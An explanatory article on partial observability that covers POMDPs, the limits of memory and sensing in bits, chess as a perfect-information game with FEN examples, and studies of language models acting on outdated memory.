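# Partial observability: when an agent's memory cannot reconstruct the state of the world

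## An agent, its memory and the world around it

Partial observability means that an agent's senses do not show it everything that affects what happens next. A doctor sees symptoms and test results but not the disease itself, and a card player bets without seeing the other hands. Control theorists, operations researchers, game theorists and computer scientists all study this condition. They use "agent" for anything that takes in information and acts, including a person, an animal, a robot or a program. An agent has to use what it remembers to make up for what it cannot see. Sometimes its memory fills the gap completely. More often it cannot, because parts of the world were never in view, the agent perceived them incorrectly, they have changed since, or the agent forgot them. Describing the remaining gap exactly requires a model of the agent, its memory and the world, but the model can be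 small.

### Two states that take turns

The *memory state*, M, is the agent's whole internal state at one moment, including the facts it has stored, its general knowledge and the plan it is about to carry out. The *world state*, W, is everything outside the agent that matters for what happens next. Time runs in steps, shown as subscripts, so Wₜ is the world state at step t and Mₜ₋₁ is the memory state one step earlier.

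Rules of chance connect each step to the next. The notation p(x | y) reads "the probability of x given y". If p(rain tomorrow | clouds today) = 0.6, then rain follows 60 percent of cloudy days. Whatever stands to the right of the bar, the probabilities of all the possibilities on the left add up to 1. The most general pair of rules for a world and an agent is then:

```
p(Wₜ | Wₜ₋₁, Mₜ₋₁)
q(Mₜ | Wₜ₋₁, Mₜ₋₁)
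```

Neither rule uses Wₜ₋₂, Mₜ₋₂ or anything earlier, so given the present state, the future does not depend on the past. This is called the *Markov property*. The pair of W and M has it, but W alone may not. For example, two identical chess positions can continue differently because the player to move has a different plan in each, and that plan is part of M.

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat the Markov property as a requirement that the present state include any aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. For example, a photograph of a thrown ball does not settle where the ball goes next, because it leaves out the ball's velocity, so W has to include the velocity. The model also assumes that there is a rule p, such as the laws of physics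 or the rules of chess, but the agent need not know it, and nobody could work it out from a single snapshot.

A further assumption simplifies the rules. The world and the memory take turns: while one changes, the other stands still. The memory then responds to the world as it is now, and the rules become:

```
p(Wₜ | Wₜ₋₁, Mₜ₋₁)
q(Mₜ | Mₜ₋₁, Wₜ)
```

A chess player who never thinks during the opponent's turn fits this description exactly. At step t the position is Wₜ, and the player has just settled on a move, so Mₜ contains the plan along with everything the player knows about chess. The player makes the move and stops thinking until the opponent has replied. The two moves together change the position from Wₜ to Wₜ₊₁, and since the opponent is outside the agent, the opponent's habits are part of p. The player then looks at the board and thinks until the next decision, which changes the memory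 from Mₜ to Mₜ₊₁. By pausing, the player loses only some thinking time. Wₜ₊₁ has to depend on Wₜ because, for most agents, the outcome of an action depends on facts that they do not have in memory. This dependence may look redundant in chess, where the player can remember the whole board.

Most activities don't proceed in turns as chess does. A driver and the traffic, for example, change at the same time. If the steps are short enough, neither changes much within a step, so it makes little difference whether they change together or in turn, and the difference disappears as the step length shrinks to zero. The order of events within a step matters just as little. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, notes that some authors let the agent observe before the world changes and others after, and that the two versions are equivalent.

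### What the agent can sense and do

In the rules so far, memory depends directly on the world, as if the agent could observe all of W at once. A rover on Mars cannot do this. A radio signal from Mars may take about fourteen minutes to reach Earth, so the rover's software has to choose most actions without help. Engineers can still send it new software, but not new hardware.

When the rover samples the air, its software can make its memory track the oxygen level, because the analyser enters a different state at each level and is wired to the central controller. No software can make the memory track the sweetness of the soil if the rover has no instrument that responds to sugars. The rover's effect on Mars is limited in the same way, since it can turn its wheels and dig but has no command that would plant a rose.

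The model therefore needs two more quantities. The *observation*, O, is what the senses deliver about the world state at one moment, and the *action*, A, is what the agent does. Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, builds his analysis on the resulting four rules:

```
p(Wₜ | Wₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁)     the world changes
σ(Oₜ | Wₜ)             the senses respond to the world
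q(Mₜ | Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ)       the memory takes in the observation
π(Aₜ | Mₜ)             the memory leads to an action
```

In a diagram of the same rules, every line runs from left to right, and each quantity depends only on those with a line into it:

```
world     W1 -----------> W2 -----------> W3
            \            /  \            /
             O1        A1    O2        A2
                \    /          \    /
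memory            M1 -----------> M2 ----------->
```

The rover's designers, once it has left Earth, control only half of this.

| Rule | On the rover | Can the designer still choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| p, the world | Martian physics, and what each motor command does to the wheels and the ground | No |
| σ, the senses | How the instruments respond to air, soil and light | No |
| q, the memory | Software that stores, combines or discards readings | Yes |
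| π, the action | Software that selects the next command | Yes |

Which rules can be changed depends on who is choosing, and when. The engineers who built the rover chose its instruments. A teacher can change what pupils notice and remember, but not their eyes. Even someone designing an agent from scratch cannot choose the laws of physics, which limit what any instrument can detect. Fox points out that the diagram is symmetrical, so exchanging observations with actions makes the world and the agent swap places. On his account, the agent is the half whose rules, q and π, adapt, while p and σ stay the same.

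A small example shows how a fixed σ limits the designer. The world state is 0 or 1, and at each step it flips with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. The sensor shows the true value with probability 0.8, the same reliability as a sensor that Spaan (2012) uses to illustrate noise in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. An agent with a blank memory looks once, when both values are equally likely. Its memory then matches the world with probability 0.8 if q copies the observation, 0.2 if q stores the opposite, and 0.5 if q always stores 1. No q does better than 0.8. In Fox's terms, the designer selects what the memory does with each observation, but σ fixes how often each observation occurs in each state of the world.

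### No clairvoyance

In the diagram, only two lines run into M2, one from M1 and one from O2. Everything the agent knows about the world comes through its memory and its senses, a restriction one could call "no clairvoyance". Formally, given Mₜ₋₁ and Oₜ, Mₜ contains no further information about Wₜ. A matching restriction, "no telekinesis", limits how the agent affects the world. Given Wₜ and Aₜ, the next world state does not depend on Mₜ, so a plan does not affect the world until it leads to an action.

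*Mutual information* measures how much gets through. It is the number of bits that knowing one quantity removes, on average, from the uncertainty about another, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The formula compares the probability of y once x is known with its probability beforehand:

```
I[X; Y] = average of log₂( p(y | x) / p(y) )
```

In the two-state example, with both values equally likely, each reading has probability 0.5 before anyone knows the state. The logarithm is log₂(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.68, when the sensor is right, which happens 80 percent of the time, and log₂(0.2 / 0.5), or about −1.32, when it is wrong. The average is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32, or about 0.28 bits, so the sensor removes a little over a quarter of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the state. A perfect sensor would remove all of it, and a sensor that gives the same reading in both states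 would remove none.

Mutual information turns "no clairvoyance" into an inequality. A theorem that Fox also relies on, the data-processing inequality, implies that no processing of a signal can increase the information it contains about its source. For the agent this gives:

```
I[Wₜ; Mₜ] ≤ I[Wₜ; (Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ)]
```

The new memory can hold no more information about the world than the old memory and the new observation together contain. If the old memory is blank, the limit in the two-state example is 0.28 bits, whatever the update rule.

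### Can an agent give itself new senses?

A sufficiently capable agent might seem able to get round this limit by improving its own senses, so that σ no longer looks fixed. A rover could build a new instrument on the spot, and a trading program could look for new streams of data. People routinely do the same when they build telescopes.

The reply is that building a new instrument changes the world and leaves σ as it was. Even an ordinary rover influences what it observes, since its soil readings get much better once its arm touches the ground. Lowering the arm changes its position relative to the ground, which is part of W, and the same σ then gives a better observation because W has changed. A newly built instrument is part of W in the same way. Suppose the agent in the two-state example could build a sensor that is right 95 percent of the time. W then has to include both the hidden value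 and whether the better sensor exists yet, and σ has to include both reliabilities from the start, 0.8 in world states without the new sensor and 0.95 in those with it. Building the sensor moves the world from a state without it to a state with it.

Sutton and Barto draw the boundary in a similar place. They propose that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment, including a robot's sensing hardware and an animal's sense organs. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, though the agent may know a great deal about what lies beyond it.

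This reply works, but it makes σ a rule about every instrument the agent could ever build. That is harmless in a definition, but no engineer could write down such a rule. One could instead let the boundary move. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can evolve as an agent's control and understanding of its environment grow. However, Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, observes that researchers can treat the same pre-processing step as part of the agent or part of the environment, and that basic quantities such as the value function (the total reward to expect from a given state onwards) depend on which they choose. For example, if a filter that sharpens a camera image belongs to the environment, O is the sharpened image. If the filter belongs to the agent, O is the raw image and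 the filter's settings are part of M. What an agent must remember therefore depends on where the boundary is placed.

### The standard model and its origin

Adding a goal to p and σ gives a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the standard model of acting on a hidden, changing state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by six items: a set of world states, a set of actions, a transition function (the rule p), a reward function, a set of observations and an observation function (the rule σ). The reward function gives the expected immediate reward for each action in each world state, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. If the observation always reveals the world state, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process.

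"Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains" opens with the example of a robot that uses a map to find its way around an office building. The robot sometimes stays put when it means to move, or goes too far, and it sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner because of sensor errors. The map doesn't show where the robot is, so the robot has to remember some of what it has done and seen to work out its location.

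The six items of a POMDP specify the problem and do not include the agent's memory. The agent deals with the problem using q and π. In principle, it could do without q and base each action on its full *history*, the sequence of all its observations and actions so far, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially. With only two possible observations per step, there are more than a million observation sequences after twenty steps. Fox therefore introduces the memory state as a summary of the history. Kaelbling and colleagues divide the agent in much the same way, into a policy, which corresponds to π, and a "state estimator", which corresponds to q and maintains a probability for each possible world state.

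The two formulations treat the last action differently, but they are easy to reconcile. In Kaelbling and colleagues' formulation, the observation function may depend on the last action as well as on the world state. Spaan notes that including the last action in the world state removes this difference. Kaelbling and colleagues' state estimator also takes the last action as an input, whereas q takes only the old memory and the new observation. An agent that needs to know its last action can store it in M, and Fox describes a memory that does this.

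The POMDP is older than its use in artificial intelligence. Reference works often trace it to Åström's 1965 journal article, *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, which followed a 1964 report he wrote for IBM's Nordic Laboratory under almost the same title. Monahan instead writes that Shiryaev and Dynkin were the first to study the control of random processes with incomplete information about the state, that Drake developed the first explicit POMDP, and that Åström and Aoki then formulated versions with a finite number of steps for control theory. Monahan also extends an earlier author's comparison of a Markov decision process to a frog jumping between lily pads. In a POMDP, fog covers the pond, and the frog is no longer sure which pad it is sitting on.

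Operations researchers developed the model further and often applied it to machine maintenance. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973), Smallwood and Sondik considered a controller who cannot see a machine's internal state, only outputs that depend probabilistically on that state. They also gave a method for computing the best policy when a finite number of decisions remain. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman introduced this work to artificial intelligence researchers, who had been working on the same kind of planning problem, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1994). They found the existing algorithms very inefficient and proposed a faster one. Their longer 1998 article, which includes the lost robot example, has become a standard reference for the model.

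## What it takes to rebuild the world from memory

In an online discussion of Fox's diagram, one reader could not see why it needed a line from the old world state to the new one. A chess player's memory contains a model of the board. That model, together with the player's chosen move and the opponent's reply, seems to settle the next board, so the old board itself looks redundant. The reader suggested a simpler diagram, in which world and memory form a single chain:

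```
W1 ---> M1 ---> W2 ---> M2 ---> W3
```

An agent can rebuild the state of the world from memory in chess, but not in general. Chess is a game of *perfect information*: each player, when moving, knows every earlier move, so a player with a good memory can rebuild the whole board. A driver cannot use memory to rebuild the traffic hidden behind a lorry, even though that traffic affects what happens next. Chess is therefore a slightly misleading example, since a model of partial observability matters most where the agent's memory and the world differ.

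### When memory determines the present

Call a world state *reconstructible* if it is a function of the memory state:

```
Wₜ = g(Mₜ)   for some function g
```

An agent's memory is enough to reconstruct the state of the world only if the same memory state can never occur with two different world states. One world state can still occur with several memory states, since two players can remember the same position and have different plans for it.

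The same condition has a form in bits. The *conditional entropy* H(Wₜ | Mₜ) is the average uncertainty about the world that remains for someone who knows the memory state:

```
H(Wₜ | Mₜ) = average of log₂( 1 / p(Wₜ | Mₜ) )
```

For a world with finitely many states, Wₜ is reconstructible exactly when H(Wₜ | Mₜ) = 0. This entropy is the average of −log p(Wₜ | Mₜ), which is never negative because no probability exceeds 1. The average is therefore zero only if p(Wₜ | Mₜ) = 1 in every case that occurs. Each memory state then corresponds to a single world state, and g maps the memory state to that world state. In the two-state example, a single reading removes 0.28 bits of the initial 1 bit of uncertainty, so H(Wₜ | Mₜ) is 0.72 bits and the state is not reconstructible.

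The definition requires memory to contain enough information to reconstruct the state, but the agent need not have reconstructed it. If a chess player has memorised the list of moves but cannot picture the board, the board is still reconstructible, because g can replay the moves. Whether chess qualifies also depends on what W includes. If the opponent's habits are part of the fixed rule p, then W is just the position, including a few facts that the rules depend on but the board does not show. If the opponent is following a plan that changes during the game, that plan affects what happens next, so it belongs in W, and the player's memory does not determine it.

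When the world state is reconstructible, g(Mₜ) can replace Wₜ in the rule for the next world state:

```
p(Wₜ₊₁ | Wₜ, Mₜ) = p(Wₜ₊₁ | g(Mₜ), Mₜ) = r(Wₜ₊₁ | Mₜ)
```

Only the memory state is left to the right of the bar, so r is a rule in memory alone. In the version of the model with actions, r adds up the results of each action a that the agent might take:

```
r(Wₜ₊₁ | Mₜ) = Σₐ π(a | Mₜ) · p(Wₜ₊₁ | g(Mₜ), a)
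```

Suppose White is about to open with the king's pawn, and this opponent replies with the king's pawn 60 percent of the time and the queenside bishop's pawn otherwise. Then r assigns probability 0.6 to the board after the king's pawn reply and 0.4 to the board after the bishop's pawn reply. Someone who knew White's memory state would learn nothing more about the next board by looking at the current one.

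In *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory*, Efroni, Jin and colleagues (2022) studied worlds where a short memory is enough to reconstruct the state. They call a POMDP "m-step decodable" if the last m observations, with the actions between them, determine the hidden state. Their example is a robot that works out its speed from its last few camera images. They proved that these short histories have the Markov property by themselves, and that the best policy based on them is also the best policy for the original problem. The agent can therefore treat its recent history as if it were the world state.

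The number of trials a learner needs grows with the number of possible stretches. With ten observations and four actions, there are up to 400 stretches of two observations and about 26 million stretches of five. Efroni and colleagues also showed that for some of these worlds, the number of trials any learner needs grows exponentially with m, the number of observations in a stretch.

### Determining, predicting and causing

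In chess, an agent's memory determines the present board. It is easy to mistakenly infer from this that memory also determines the next board, or even that memory alone causes it.

Even when an agent knows the current board exactly, the next board can be uncertain because the opponent is free to choose a move. In the example with White's opening move, H(Wₜ | Mₜ) is zero, but H(Wₜ₊₁ | Mₜ) is 0.97 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin toss. The reverse can also happen. Someone who doesn't know whether the lamp in the next room is on, but is about to press a master switch that turns everything off, already knows that the lamp will be off at the next step.

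Causation is harder to separate from the rest, because r gives the right probabilities for the next board from memory alone. We can isolate it by changing the board without changing the memory. Suppose that, in a casual game in a park, White has decided on a pawn move and is looking away when a passer-by slides White's queen one square, into the path of a black bishop. White makes the pawn move without checking the rest of the board, and Black takes the queen. White's memory state when making the move was the same as it would have been without the passer-by, but the next board is different. The next board depended on the actual board, so the line from the old world state to the new one belongs in the diagram, even for chess.

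In a tournament, *Article 7* of the Laws of Chess of FIDE, the international federation, would require players who discovered the error to return to the position before the piece was displaced, or to the last position they can identify. Until somebody notices, play continues from the wrong position. White's memory might help restore the right one, but only if White acts on it, for example by calling the arbiter. The score sheets and the opponent's recollection can also help, but they are outside White, and they become part of W as soon as they affect what happens next.

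Nobody could learn this from records of undisturbed games, because in those records the same memory never occurs with two different boards. The same problem arises whenever causes are inferred from data in which one variable determines another. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives an example in which X causes and fully determines Y, and Y causes Z. Once X is known, Y adds no information about Z, so the PC algorithm, a standard method for inferring causal diagrams, deletes the line from Y to Z even though Y is the real cause. In chess the board causes the memory, so the causal direction is reversed, but the memory still determines the board, and this hides the line in the same way.

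The two sides of the exchange were reading the lines differently. The reader's chain correctly summarizes the probabilities in undisturbed games. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that a causal model also predicts the effects of interventions, such as moving the queen. If the chain is read as a causal model, it gives the wrong answer.

A player who looks back at the board still has to trust what they see over what they remember. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested language models in a similar situation. Each model had to cross an eight-by-eight grid of ice and holes, with a written memory of which squares were safe. They then changed clusters of squares, which left about 14 percent of the memory's entries out of date, and showed the model the whole current grid. GPT-4o fell into a hole in 74.4 percent of runs with the old memory and 28.0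 percent with no memory. The gap was smaller for newer models, at 49.6 versus 30.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 versus 8 percent for Qwen3.6-Plus.

The models could always see the current grid, so they had everything they needed to reconstruct the world. They only had to ignore old memory entries that contradicted the grid. When GPT-4o checked the entries against the grid before acting and discarded those it judged out of date, its death rate fell to 31.6 percent. An agent can therefore act on outdated information even when it has what it needs to reconstruct the current state of the world.

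### Four ways to lose track of the world

Reconstruction fails when the agent never observed part of the world, observed it with error, has not looked since it changed, or has forgotten what it saw.

| What went wrong | Example | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| Never observed | A face-down card is equally likely to be any of the four aces | 2 bits |
| Observed with error | The sensor in the two-state example, right 80 percent of the time, gives a single reading | 0.72 bits |
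| Changed since | The agent saw the two-state value perfectly one step ago, and the value flips with probability 0.2 | 0.72 bits |
| Forgotten | A driver parked on one of four equally likely levels and remembers only whether it was in the upper or the lower half | 1 bit |

The faulty reading and the outdated one leave the agent equally uncertain, because its best guess is wrong with probability 0.2 in both cases. A more accurate sensor would help with the faulty reading but not with the outdated one, which was perfect when the agent took it. To resolve the uncertainty from the outdated reading, the agent has to look again.

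Looking again also reduces errors but never eliminates them. *Optimistic MLE* (2022), a paper on learning in partially observed settings, includes a world that stays in one of two equally likely states, which the agent reads correctly 99 percent of the time. After two readings that agree, only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty remain. About 2 percent of the time the two readings disagree, and the agent is back to a full bit. Every sequence of readings is possible in both states, so H(Wₜ | Mₜ) approaches zero as readings accumulate but never reaches it.

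Almost no world with a noisy sensor is reconstructible by the strict definition, so researchers have looked for measures of how close a world comes to being reconstructible. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) uses the average probability that the best guess of the state from the full history is wrong. This "decodability error" is zero when the history determines the state, and it is 0.2 for one reading in the two-state example.

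Song and colleagues also tried reconstruction on simulated walking bodies seen through a camera. They trained neural networks to predict the body's state from up to five recent images. On a scale where always guessing the average would score about 1, the error was 0.006 for the angle of the left elbow but 0.82 for the angular velocity of the left ankle. The high error shows only that the particular g they trained did not recover the velocity accurately. They caution that it does not prove the images lack the information, since a bigger network or more data might have extracted it.

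*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) uses a different measure: the probability ρ of guessing the state correctly from the current observation alone, in whichever state is hardest to guess. In the two-state example, ρ is 0.8. If the agent knew that a guess was right, it could disregard everything before that moment, because of the Markov property. It never knows which guesses were right, but it can be confident that at least one recent guess was, since the chance that five readings in a row are all wrong is about 1 in 3,000.

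Dobson and colleagues use this to find nearly optimal policies in time that, for any fixed ρ, grows much more slowly than exponentially. But a positive ρ does not mean that the sensor is useful. In a world with two states, an agent with a blank sensor can achieve a ρ of 0.5 by guessing at random.

A change in the world is often harder to notice than an error, because if no observation reveals the change, the outdated memory entry looks the same as when the agent stored it. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) calls this "silent environment drift" and points out that it matters more for acting than for answering questions. An assistant that answers from an outdated memory gives a wrong answer, but one that acts on it may send an irreversible payment to the wrong place.

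When evidence of a change arrives, the agent still has to work out which of its memories the change affects. Someone who mentions a new job in another city has probably also changed address and commute. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 400 scenarios in which new evidence conflicted with something in memory. The models struggled to recognise when one change should invalidate related memories, and they often accepted questions that assumed the old situation still held.

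An agent that knows how its world tends to change can plan for those changes. *The Bayesian Agent* (2012), an essay on how an agent should update its memory, uses the wind on Mars as an example. A rover's designers do not know what the wind will be at landing, but they may know whether it is likely to change every five minutes, and can use that to decide how often the rover should measure it.

Forgetting differs from the other failures because the agent's history still contains the answer. The driver in the car park read the right sign, and a complete record of the day would show where the car is. However, the update rule q has no access to that record, so, as *The Bayesian Agent* points out, whatever the agent has not kept is lost unless the agent observes it again. A designer who controls only q can do more about forgetting than about the other three failures, at least while memory has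 room. Some forgetting is harmless, since last week's parking level is of no use once the car has moved.

### Each failure can happen without the others

Each example in the table has only one failure. The face-down card stays the same, and the agent has neither misread nor forgotten it. The driver read the sign correctly, and the car has not moved. Fixing any three of the four failures can therefore leave the fourth unfixed.

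A world that stands still can remain hidden indefinitely, as the card does. An agent can also have the world in plain view and fail to keep up because it changes too fast. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this second problem with three video games that do not wait for the player. The agents used DeepSeek language models, and each game advanced one step whenever the model had produced a set number of tokens (pieces of words), so long deliberation used up game time. When that number was cut from 32,000 to 4,000, the average score of an agent that planned at length fell from 0.92 to 0.05, out of a possible 1.

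In the game Snake, for example, this agent saw the board when it began to think, but the snake kept moving while the agent was thinking. The agent then followed a plan for a position that no longer existed and hit a wall. Wen and colleagues did better by running a second, faster model alongside the planner to adjust the plan based on the latest board. This combination scored 0.58 under the tightest limit.

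In the opposite case, an agent can reconstruct the state of the world even though its observations contain no information about it. *Optimistic MLE* describes a world with two states that both produce the same observation. The agent knows the starting state, and after that its last action alone determines the state, so an agent that remembers its last action knows the state exactly.

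## What a chess player sees and what must be remembered

A chess player can rebuild the whole position from memory because chess has perfect information, which means that each player knows all the moves so far. Looking at the current board gives a player less information than knowing those moves.

### What perfect information means

Game theorists describe a game as a tree that branches at every move. Each point in the tree stands for everything that has happened so far, so two sequences of moves that produce the same board lead to different points. An *information set* is a group of points that a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move. A game has perfect information if every information set contains exactly one point.

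White has twenty possible first moves in chess. Black sees which one White played, so Black's first decision involves twenty information sets with one member each. Now suppose the first player in rock-paper-scissors writes down a choice and covers it. The second player faces three possible situations and cannot tell them apart, so all three belong to one information set. The definition assumes that players remember what they saw. A chess player who forgets how the game went can no longer distinguish two histories that end in the same board.

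Perfect information is easy to confuse with three other properties. A game has *complete information* if the players know the rules and one another's payoffs. It is *deterministic* if it has no dice or other chance events. Its current scene is *fully observable* if a player can tell everything that matters for the rest of the game from what they can see at that moment.

Backgammon has perfect information but is not deterministic. Both players see every roll and every move, and the next roll is unknown only because it hasn't happened yet. Rock-paper-scissors is deterministic and has complete information, but not perfect information. When a child plays chess against a parent who may be trying to lose, the child knows every move but not the parent's aim, so the information is perfect but incomplete. Game theorists often model this by adding a hidden first move in which chance picks the parent's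 aim, and this makes the information imperfect as well.

A player who can see the whole current state of a game may still lack perfect information, which requires knowing the earlier moves. In a simple form of Nim, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A substitute who takes over halfway sees the pile but does not know the moves that led to it. The substitute is not at a disadvantage, because only the size of the pile and whose turn it is affect the rest of the game.

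| Game | Perfect information | Complete information | Deterministic | Scene fully observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Backgammon | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rock-paper-scissors with a covered choice | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chess against a parent who may want to lose | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nim, for a late substitute | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What the board leaves out

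A chess player can see every piece, but several rules in FIDE's Laws of Chess depend on earlier moves. Castling, a joint move of the king and a rook, is illegal if either piece has already moved. A pawn that advances two squares can be captured *en passant*, as if it had advanced only one, but only on the next move. A player can claim a draw when the same position appears for the third time, or when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The game ends in a draw without a claim at the fifth appearance, or after seventy-five such moves by each side.

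The following two games produce the same board, with White to move. White's move comes first in each pair, and "e4" means a pawn moves to column e, row 4.

```
Game 1:   1. e4 d5   2. e5 a6
Game 2:   1. e4 a6   2. e5 d5

8   r n b q k b n r
7   . p p . p p p p
6   p . . . . . . .
5   . . . p P . . .
4   . . . . . . . .
3   . . . . . . . .
2   P P P P . P P P
1   R N B Q K B N R
    a b c d e f g h      (capitals are White's pieces)
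```

White has 30 legal moves in Game 1 and 31 in Game 2. The extra move is capturing the d5 pawn en passant, which is legal because in Game 2 Black has just advanced that pawn two squares. Someone who walks up to the board at this point cannot tell whether the capture is legal.

Sometimes the difference has no effect until later. Suppose both players open with their king's pawns, step their kings forward and then step them back. The board looks as it did after the pawn moves, and the legal moves are the same, since other pieces still block castling. But because the kings have moved, neither player can castle for the rest of the game. The world state therefore has to include facts that don't yet affect which moves are legal.

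Chess programs usually store a position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation, or FEN, a line of text with six fields. Here are the lines for the two games above:

```
Game 1:  rnbqkbnr/1pp1pppp/p7/3pP3/8/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq -  0 3
Game 2:  rnbqkbnr/1pp1pppp/p7/3pP3/8/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq d6 0 3
```

The first field gives the pieces row by row, and "w" means White is to move. "KQkq" means both players still have the right to castle on either side. The fourth field gives the square where a pawn would land after capturing en passant, and only this field differs between the two lines. The last two fields are the number of half-moves (moves by one player) since the last capture or pawn move and the number of the coming move.

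FEN omits the earlier positions, so it does not show how often a position has appeared. The next two games both bring all the knights back to their starting squares ("N" stands for knight):

```
Game 3:   1. Nf3 Nf6   2. Ng1 Ng8   3. Nf3 Nf6   4. Ng1 Ng8
Game 4:   1. Nf3 Nf6   2. Nc3 Nc6   3. Nb1 Nb8   4. Ng1 Ng8
```

Games 3 and 4 end with the same FEN line. However, the starting position has appeared three times in Game 3 and only twice in Game 4, so White can claim a draw only in Game 3.

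FEN also contains more than the rules require. The move number has no effect on play, and the notation gives an en passant square after every two-square pawn advance, even if no enemy pawn is in position to capture. A complete state would combine the relevant parts of FEN with a list of the positions since the last capture or pawn move. The list can omit earlier positions, which cannot recur because captures and pawn moves are irreversible.

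### From the moves to the board, and back

The list of moves contains all of this information, including the castling rights and both draw counts. A player who remembers the moves can therefore reconstruct the full state of the game, but a player who sees only the current board cannot.

FIDE's tournament rules normally require both players to write down every move, so they don't have to rely on memory alone to check a claim of repetition. The players are responsible for that check, under an arbiter's supervision. In rapid chess, players need not write anything down, but they can still claim a repetition.

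Working backwards from the board to the moves is much harder, because many games can lead to the same position. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) tested OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra on twelve problems of this kind. In seven, the model had to find a legal game of an exact length that ends in a given position. In four, it had to find the only possible final moves, and in one, both possible last moves. It gave the correct final answer in 2 of 24 attempts without tools and in 6 of 24 when it could run code.

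In one attempt, the model found a legal game of 47 half-moves and concluded that the requested 45 were impossible because a pawn on g6 would block a bishop. In a correct solution, the bishop passes through g6 before the pawn arrives. The model had assumed that what was true of one possible history was true of all of them. Pricope chose most of the problems partly based on the model's earlier results, so the scores do not measure how well it handles such problems in general.

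### Why an engine can start from the position

A player who knows the full state can choose a move without recovering the past, because the best result each side can force from that state is the same however the state arose.

*Backward induction* finds this result by starting from the end of the game. In Nim with one pile, a player who faces one or two counters takes them all and wins. A player who faces three must leave one or two, and so loses against good play. A player who faces four or five can leave three and win. By the same reasoning, every multiple of three is a losing position for the player to move. The calculation doesn't use the earlier moves that led to the current pile.

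The same method works for chess. Give a win for White the value 1, a draw 0 and a win for Black −1, and let s be a full state of the game:

```
V(s) = the result                                   if the game is over at s
V(s) = the highest value among the next states      if White is to move
V(s) = the lowest value among the next states       if Black is to move
```

This requires every game to end, which the seventy-five-move rule guarantees. Sixteen pawns can make at most 96 moves, since each is at most six rows from the far side, and there can be at most 30 captures. So at most 126 moves can reset the count, and no game can last longer than 127 × 75 = 9,525 moves. Therefore, either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published an early version of this result in 1913, using a different argument. The equations do not show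 which of the three is true of chess, because there are far too many positions to work through.

V(s) depends only on what can happen after s, so a chess engine can start from the position without a record of how the players reached it. It searches some way ahead and estimates the values of the positions it reaches. A FEN line doesn't list earlier positions, however, so an engine that receives nothing else may throw away a win by repeating a position for the third time. Chess programs therefore often send the engine the recent moves too. The same method works for backgammon if the engine also averages over the possible dice rolls. It does not carry over directly to chess variants with unseen pieces, where a player's best move can depend on what can be inferred from earlier moves about the hidden position.

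### What stays hidden about the opponent

Chess has perfect information, but the agent's environment also includes the opponent, whose plans, habits and weaknesses may be hidden. A player who wants only the value that backward induction guarantees can ignore these, because that value holds against every opponent. To win from a drawn position, however, a player has to guess what this opponent will get wrong, and the earlier moves are evidence. If the opponent has already overlooked two knight attacks, it may be worth setting up a third, even though the board would look the same against a stronger player.

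*Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes an earlier finding that language models trained on records of chess games estimate the players' strength as well as the locations of the pieces. It also cites a study in which language models performed substantially better when they received the full list of moves. Once the FEN is known, the earlier moves affect a position's value only through repetitions. The list may have helped because it gave clues about the players, or because its format was closer to the models' training data.

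### Dobrev's chess world

The player discussed so far knows the rules. The computer scientist Dimiter Dobrev uses chess to ask how an agent could come to understand a world when it starts without such knowledge. In *Language for Description of Worlds* (2020), his agent sees only one square at a time. It can move its eye one square in any of four directions, lift the piece it sees, and put down the piece it has lifted. Dobrev limited its view to make the world partially observable, because he considers the ability to imagine the unseen part of the world an agent's most important trait. Before the agent can survey the whole board and remember it, it has to discover that there is a board and learn how its eye moves.

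Dobrev argues that the agent should not try to learn this world as a POMDP. Chess has around 10⁴⁵ positions by the estimate he uses, and the eye can be on any of 64 squares, giving about 10⁴⁷ states. No agent could live long enough to fill in a table of that size from experience. This is a strong argument against tables, but a POMDP does not have to be a table. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and specify what happens in each of those states.

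His own proposal is close to that idea. The agent describes the world with many small graphs, each covering one pattern. A graph for the days of the week, for example, has seven states, and midnight moves the world from one to the next. Other graphs describe how the pieces move. Dobrev wrote the descriptions for chess himself and hopes that a program could find them by searching, but he does not demonstrate this.

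*AI That Thinks in Its Mind* (2025) hides the whole board from the agent. The agent names the square to move from and the square to move to, then learns the result and the opponent's reply. If the move was illegal, the agent also learns which of four kinds of mistake it made. It can use illegal moves as experiments, since the type of mistake reveals whether one of its own pieces is on the first square.

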